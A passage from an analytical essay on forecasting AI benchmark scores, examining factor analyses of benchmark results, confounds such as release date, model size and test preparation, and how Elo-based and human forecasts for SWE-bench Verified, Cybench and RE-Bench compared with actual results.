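Zhu then subtracted a linear date trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop.

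The share also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. It rises to 90.2% with one configuration per model, 91.8% with logits and 94.5% with ranks. Each of these choices changes the share by more than the date adjustment did.

The date could matter a lot even if a drop of this size were measured precisely. Suppose the 12 constructed benchmarks share an ability instead of a pure date trend, and the date explains half of the variation in that ability. Removing the date lowers the correlations from 0.8 to 0.67, but PC-1's share falls only from 82% to 69%.

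How closely capability follows the date also depends on the period covered. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, which is stronger than in Zhu's sample. If capability rose by 14 points a year and models released on the same day had a standard deviation of 10 points, the date would explain 14% of the variance among models from a single year and 72% among models from a four-year period. A high R² with date may therefore only show that a study covers a long period.

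*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reduced this problem by splitting 53 models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. In both groups, benchmarks meant to test the same capability correlated no more closely with each other than with benchmarks meant to test something else. Mixing old and new models therefore isn't the only reason the scores don't show distinct abilities, although each group probably still covers many months of progress.

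Zhu's prediction test is stronger evidence that the common factor contains more than the date. It hides one economic benchmark at a time and predicts held-out models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The errors are in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark's scores, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Predictors | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
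| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| "First factor only" | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus model characteristics | 0.438 | 0.800 |

In the constructed case, an average of the other benchmarks would predict slightly less accurately than the date. Here the average predicts far better than date and model scale together, and it explains more than half of the variation they leave unexplained. Models of similar age and size therefore differ in something that affects many benchmarks at once.

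The test somewhat favors the average. The other economic benchmarks remain among the predictors, and a prediction for Terminal-Bench v2.1 can use scores on the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard. The training data can also include one setting of a model while the test data includes another. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all the economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test.

Using three factors instead of the average reduces the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain remains when each model appears only once, but it depends on the type of regression. Three factors increase the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, both of which are based on decision trees. Zhu points out that these methods also fit the data worse overall. Still, the evidence here for using several factors is much weaker than the evidence for using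 an index at all.

### Why "first factor only" predicts so badly

An R² of 0.110 looks alarming for anyone who forecasts through PC-1. But the predictor in that row is not PC-1. Zhu's paper contains several quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 79.4% of total variance |
| First factor before rotation | 74.5% of common variance |
| First factor after rotation, scored with the factor correlations | R² of 0.505 with release date |
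| First factor after rotation, scored without them | R² of 0.110 as the only predictor |

Rotation, which Sloth also used, spreads the shared variance over several factors. In Zhu's date-adjusted solution, the first rotated factor mostly reflects agentic work, the second academic knowledge, and the third physics and hard reasoning. General capability then appears as correlations between the factors rather than in any single factor. Two of those correlations are about 0.7.

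The scoring formula then removes much of what is left. For correlated factors, the standard weights are R⁻¹ΛΦ, where R contains the correlations between benchmarks, Λ the loadings of benchmarks on factors, and Φ the correlations between factors. According to the paper's appendix, the prediction test uses R⁻¹Λ. Omitting Φ removes part of what each factor has in common with the others.

An example with two factors, F1 and F2, that have a correlation of 0.7 shows the effect. Without Φ, the score for the first factor becomes (F1 − 0.7 × F2)/0.51. A model one standard deviation above average on both factors scores 0.59. A model half a standard deviation above average on F1 and half below on F2 is average overall, but it scores 1.67 because the formula mostly measures how far F1 exceeds F2. The score's correlation with the sum of the two factors is only 0.39, an R² of 0.15, which is close to what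 Zhu found.

This score contains little information about the target. Overfitting does not explain the error, which was almost as large on the training data (0.933) as on the test data (0.950). The three factors together predict so well because a regression can recombine their scores.

PC-1 weights benchmarks nearly equally when they correlate this closely, so the plain average, with an R² of 0.771, is a much better guide to how well PC-1 would perform.

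### Whether the factor is model size

Kearns could test his claim that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size, because the parameter counts of his 4,395 open models are public. For each of 19 BBH tasks, he fitted a logistic curve predicting score from size, then analyzed the residuals. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the residuals. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance. Size therefore explains part of the common factor but leaves a large part unexplained.

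Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory. In an ordinary factor analysis, it accounted for 72% of the common variance and had an R² of 0.474 with the logarithm of model size. In his structured model, which includes size and uses a logistic link, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, one of his own comparisons undermines this explanation. A version with the logistic link but no information about size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change in the link rather than the addition of size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still correlate with size, with R² between 0.38 and 0.55.

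His held-out predictions are more useful to a forecaster. On the logistic scale, the mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. Both capability estimates predicted better than size on all 19 tasks, so they contain information that size does not.

The evidence that factor analysis beats PCA is much weaker. The structured model did better on 12 tasks, but about 70% of its average advantage comes from a single task about working out when events happened. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, which matches a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing the errors by task gives about 0.18, which is still too high to rule out chance.

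### Preparation for the test

Release date could also track how well developers prepare their models for benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this preparation from training on the test questions, which is cheating. It treats adding practice questions in the same format, or choosing training data that raises benchmark scores, as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

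One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same training compute, newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The study then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero.

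Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned only the older models. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, gaps similar to the newer models' lead. Memorised answers don't seem to be the main cause of that lead, because newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

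Part of the upward trend on these benchmarks therefore came from preparation, and this source of improvement can run out. Suppose a score rises from 20% to 60% in two years, and 19 of the 40 points come from preparation that every developer now does. Extending the line by a year gives 80%, but if only the other 21 points reflect continuing progress, the score should reach about 70%. An index averages out preparation for individual benchmarks, but it will also rise faster than capability if developers start preparing for most of its benchmarks at the same time.

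Test preparation might even be the source of the common factor. The best test of this is in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They fine-tuned 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

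Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that they rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of the variance in scores that a single number per model (PC-1) can explain rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone.

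The common factor became stronger when all models received the same preparation, whereas it should have weakened if preparation had created it. In this sample, unequal preparation mostly obscured an ordering that already existed. Before any fine-tuning, the base models' ability to predict new text from 2025 ranked them much as their benchmark scores did after fine-tuning (average tau of 0.78), so fine-tuning can't have created that ordering.

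The selection of models and benchmarks limits how far this result extends. The smallest model has 70 million parameters, so the models' abilities vary very widely, which raises PC-1's share both before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve, and this may have favoured their conclusion. Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none involves an agent working through a long task.

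The question remains open for closed frontier models, because outsiders often can't fine-tune them and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. For example, nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether the "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's data reflects a lasting strength or more practice on agentic tasks.

Forecasters have to predict published scores, which reflect whatever preparation the developer chose to do. Even if one factor determined how well every model would score after equal preparation, a forecaster would also have to guess how hard developers will work on that kind of task.

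### One factor, three or eight

Studies disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight.

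| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Rule for choosing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | Fit of models based on theories of human intelligence |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of the variance |

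Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. With few models, random eigenvalues are large, which raises the threshold. In Zhu's data, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, but its actual eigenvalue was 0.91. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total of 12, so a second would have needed almost two thirds of the remainder to pass. In random data the size of Kearns's table, the largest eigenvalue would be only about 1.14, so much smaller factors can pass.

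Keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 has the opposite problem and keeps too many factors when there are many tests and few models. In random data with 60 models and 44 tests, about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1. Even if one factor explained half of the variance and the rest were noise, about seven other eigenvalues would still exceed 1. The rule alone is therefore weak evidence for the eight factors. However, Maimon and colleagues report that the factors stay similar when some tasks or models are left out, which suggests that they aren't mostly noise. The researchers don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

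The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds. Burnell and colleagues included tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and these formed a separate factor. Zhu's table has no such tests. The two studies that found a single factor both used data from Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Some of the disagreement is only about description, since three strongly correlated factors can equally be described as one general factor and some smaller differences. A forecaster can choose the number of factors that predicts best. In Zhu's linear regressions, the gain over the plain average grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five, although parallel analysis had supported only one.

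The smaller differences can matter even when a single rating doesn't show them. Maimon and colleagues show two models with nearly equal Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but very different profiles across the eight skills.

The common factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that PC-1's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. But the last group has only four models, and in a sample that small PC-1 would have a share of about 60% by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger table from 2026 still has a dominant first component.

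### Prediction and causation

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about a similar factor in human test scores, usually called *g*. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of the term. It can refer to the statistical regularity that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, or to a single mental capacity that causes this regularity. The evidence for the regularity is strong, but it doesn't establish the cause.

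A theory from 1916 shows how a common factor can arise without a single cause. If there are 100 small, unrelated, equally important skills and each benchmark draws on a random 70 of them, any two benchmarks will share about 49 skills and so have a correlation of about 49/70, or 0.7. Across 12 such benchmarks, the first principal component explains about 73% of the variance, even though hardly any skill contributes to all 12.

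Burnham's caution about separate abilities applies to this kind of factor. If developers start to concentrate on a few skills, an index could rise because its benchmarks test those skills, while scores on a target benchmark that requires other skills stay flat.

None of the factor analyses can distinguish such a factor from a single general ability, because they only use data from finished models. Kearns calls model size an "upstream cause" when motivating his model, but also says his results do not support causal claims. The fine-tuning experiments are more informative because the researchers intervened on the models. They raised older models' GSM8K scores by 22 points with very little extra compute, so a score can rise substantially without the larger training runs that usually accompany such a rise.

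Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. The difference matters most for unfamiliar benchmarks, where acquired expertise may not transfer. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten recent models, and the models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on the visual version of one test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with those averages. Among the six models with scores on both, the same puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a general index may predict scores on visual puzzles poorly.

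## How forecasts made through Elo turned out

In a February 2025 Apollo Research study, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from a model's release date and then the score from Elo. This method had done well in their backtest. They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The low-elicitation forecast assumes the simple agent software they wrote themselves, and the high-elicitation forecast assumes the best publicly known set-up. For RE-Bench, they made only a low-elicitation forecast.

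Most of the results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which lists the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | Above 59.9% | At least 6 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | No comparable score | – |
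| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the 80.9% score, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The closest comparison for the low-elicitation forecast is a leaderboard on which models get only a command line. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on that leaderboard. GPT-5 Mini is a small model, so the forecast of 54% for the best model was clearly too low.

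The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the forecast error could be 0.31 instead of 0.40. Both scores are above the expert baseline of 1, while the forecast was well below it.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. The first two rows assume high elicitation.

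| Milestone | Forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Best score still 80.9% in late February 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Almost certainly reached in February 2026 |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Reached by the end of 2025 |

Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached the 90% milestone on Cybench in February 2026, ten months before the central forecast and two months before the forecast interval began. This is uncertain because Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, lists 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) dates from February. A perfect score on 35 tasks means at least 87.5% on all 40, and solving one of the other five would bring it to 90%.

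The RE-Bench result fell within the forecast interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, which made that likely. For SWE-bench Verified, the best score would have had to rise nine points in about a month to meet the central forecast.

### The Elo trend or the score curve

The models' ratings and scores, listed in the study's appendix, are enough to reconstruct the low-elicitation forecasts. Seven of the models had a higher rating than any earlier model on the list, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1106 to o1 at 1335. A line fitted to these seven ratings rises by 77 points a year and reaches about 1400 in January 2026. At a rating of 1400, logistic curves fitted to all the rated models give 54% on SWE-bench Verified, 55% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench, the same as the published forecasts.

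The top Arena rating rose much faster than this line. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports a rating of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. The line was then at about 1390 and rising 77 points a year, so the model was about 110 points, or about 17 months, ahead of it.

We can then put Gemini 3 Pro's actual rating into the old curves. The result depends on how far Arena's scale had moved since early 2025, so the table shows the result under three assumptions about that movement.

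| Gemini 3 Pro's rating on the early-2025 scale | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1501 (scale did not move) | 81% | 88% | 1.09 |
| 1451 (scale rose by 50 points) | 69% | 75% | 0.92 |
| 1401 (scale rose by 100 points) | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Reported score | 76% | 82% (best model) | 1.04 or 1.13 |

If the Elo scale did not shift, the old curves were very accurate and nearly all of the error came from the Elo trend. If the scale rose by 100 points, the trend was right and the curves were wrong. Arena changed how it weighted and filtered votes during 2025, so the scale may well have shifted. Comparing the ratings of the same 2024 models in both snapshots would show by how much.

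The Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use votes, also rose faster once reasoning models arrived, so a real acceleration is likely. But the reported scores come from more generous set-ups than the low-elicitation curves assume. Some of the agreement in the first row could therefore be luck, with an inflated rating making up for the missing elicitation.

The error in the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified must come from the second step, the curve that converts ratings to scores. If the rating forecast of 1400 was right, the curve predicted 87%, but the best model scored 80.9%. If the true rating was higher, the curve's error was even larger. The forecasts of 87% in January and 90% around March imply a curve steep enough to predict roughly 97% at a rating of 1501.

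One likely reason is that Pimpale and colleagues fitted this curve to both scores from their own simple set-up and the best scores from public leaderboards. If the leaderboard scores came mostly from stronger models, some of the gain from better software would look like a gain from a higher rating. The curve would then be too steep, and its forecasts for future models would be too high.

### Elicitation and extra computation

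Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when run with the researchers' software and 62.2% with the best public software, a gap of 1.2 units on the logistic scale. The reconstructed curve has a slope of 0.013 per rating point, so changing the software around the model was equivalent to gaining about 93 Elo points, or 1.2 years of progress at the rate of the fitted trend.

The simple set-up gave models a command line, a Python environment and a file editor, but stopped them after 50 messages. The best public set-ups add prompts written for the benchmark, extra attempts or other ways to use more computation. Even a simple set-up can be improved a lot. Epoch AI still runs models in a basic loop, but its scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded the tools, the test environment and the token limits. A data series that combines its scores from before and after that month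 would therefore contain a jump not caused by new models.

Pimpale and colleagues expected a much smaller elicitation gap on Cybench because developers had put less effort into it. But Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the Claude model that scored 20% in Pimpale and colleagues' set-up had a published score of 35%. They later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. A forecast can therefore start from an outdated record because a better result is hard to find.

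On RE-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51 in the data used for the forecast. It scored 0.61 when only the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task counted. Adding this difference on the logistic scale raises the forecast from 0.73 to about 0.85, still far below the result. The better elicitation available in 2024 therefore explains only a small part of the forecast's error.

Reasoning models are a more likely explanation for the rest. The forecasts used very little data from such models, and the method doesn't account for the computation a model uses while answering. Apollo Research warned in its summary that, for this reason, some of the researchers considered the forecasts too conservative.

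Later results fit that warning but don't isolate the effect of extra computation. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on RE-Bench in Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on reasoning. This equals the best of eight attempts by human experts with eight hours each. But part of the gain over Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 presumably comes from the newer model. In cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind found no sign that Deep Think made Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable, even with a lot of computation.

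RE-Bench averages can also hide large differences between tasks. In a task that involves speeding up a fine-tuning program, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. A few results like this can raise the average above 1 even if the model remains below expert level on other tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified as a target

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. One reason was that its audit had found faulty tasks, which might limit scores to about 84%. If that is the ceiling, a model could have reached the forecast of 87% only by guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required.

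Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or solutions had been in models' training data. To test for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, reproduced a four-line change and the comment above it.

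Since faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, even an accurate forecast wouldn't mean that the forecaster had predicted coding ability correctly.

Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks kept scores near 80%. It estimates the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which would be 16% of the benchmark. The two may partly disagree about what counts as faulty, since OpenAI included tasks that a flaw makes extremely difficult as well as impossible ones. A model can solve a faulty task if it remembers the solution, so the 87% doesn't prove that those tasks are fair.

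Scores from early 2026 support the idea that results on SWE-bench Verified were nearing an upper limit. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the Cybench score rose from 89% to 100%, while the SWE-bench Verified score went from 80.9% to 80.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 4 points over Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified but 11 on SWE-Bench Pro. Four of the five leading models that Google DeepMind compared on SWE-bench Verified scored between 79.6% and 80.8%. A limit set by the tasks is a more natural explanation for this clustering than a sudden halt in coding progress, though these scores don't establish exactly where the limit is.

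A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model scoring 80% can do 80% of real work.

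### ForecastBench's projection

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, also used Arena scores to project when AI would match the best human forecasters. They asked 17 language models and two groups of people to estimate the probability of future events. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

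On the 200 questions that people also answered, the median forecast of superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. The general public's median forecast scored 0.121 and the best model scored 0.122. That model was given prediction markets' forecasts on some questions, and the best score from a model without them was 0.136.

Models with higher Arena scores made better forecasts. The correlation between Arena score and forecasting score, where lower is better, was −0.68, so the Arena score accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in forecasting scores. Karger and colleagues extended a straight line to project that models would match the superforecasters at an Arena score of about 1406, with a 95% interval from 1346 to 1633. However, the equation printed with their graph reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.096 at about 1376, and rounding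 can explain only a few points of the difference. A similar projection from training compute had an even wider interval, whose upper end was almost 900 times its lower end.

Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1501 is 95 points above the projected level. The printed equation predicts a Brier score of 0.059 for a model with that rating, far better than the superforecasters' score. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that in July 2026 the best AI systems were still slightly behind top professional forecasters, by about 31 to 36 on the scale it uses, and would catch up in about six months.

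This suggests that the projected rating was too low, but the evidence is indirect. The July estimate extends an earlier trend and uses a different test and a different group of people. It also adds nine months of progress for software designed for forecasting, and several people in the field thought nine months was too little. Arena's scale may also have risen after 2024, and if it rose by 95 points, Gemini 3 Pro had only just reached the projected level. The original interval includes 1501, so a model with that rating could fall short of the superforecasters without contradicting the projection.

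The projection didn't include a date, so any real error in it must come from the relation between Arena scores and forecasting accuracy, not from a faster rise in Elo. That relation could easily weaken, because voters who like an answer rarely know whether a probability in it is well judged.

### How human forecasters did

The Elo forecasts can be compared with forecasts people made over the same period. Binksmith and colleagues collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same questions. Its estimates, each from 16 people or fewer, are in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* and *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024). The Elo column shows the high-elicitation forecasts where they exist.

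| Benchmark | Through Elo | Survey median | Forecasting site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the Elo forecasts were about as good as human judgement. All three forecasts were too high on the first benchmark and too low on the second. On RE-Bench, people did much better, but they were predicting the best score from any set-up that cost no more than human experts, while the Elo forecast assumed little elicitation.

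The survey's Cybench forecast was less accurate because respondents started from an outdated record of 35%. If they had started from o1's 45% and expected the same improvement on the logistic scale, their median would have been about 71%. Some respondents also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark. An Elo curve can't take this into account, which made its forecast more accurate in this case.

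People could also react to news that had not yet affected the ratings. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and later ones were somewhat too high. The overall median forecast of 40% nearly matched the actual result of 40.7%, partly because these errors offset each other.

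Respondents judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. Their 80% intervals contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 87% for RE-Bench and 70% for Cybench. The speed of progress on Cybench surprised respondents, and the Elo method's 95% interval for the Cybench milestone probably missed the result as well.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%. Since forecasters who did not use Elo made the same kind of error, the overestimate on this benchmark is weak evidence against Elo in particular. A shared assumption that scores would keep climbing quickly until they approached 90% explains it at least as well.
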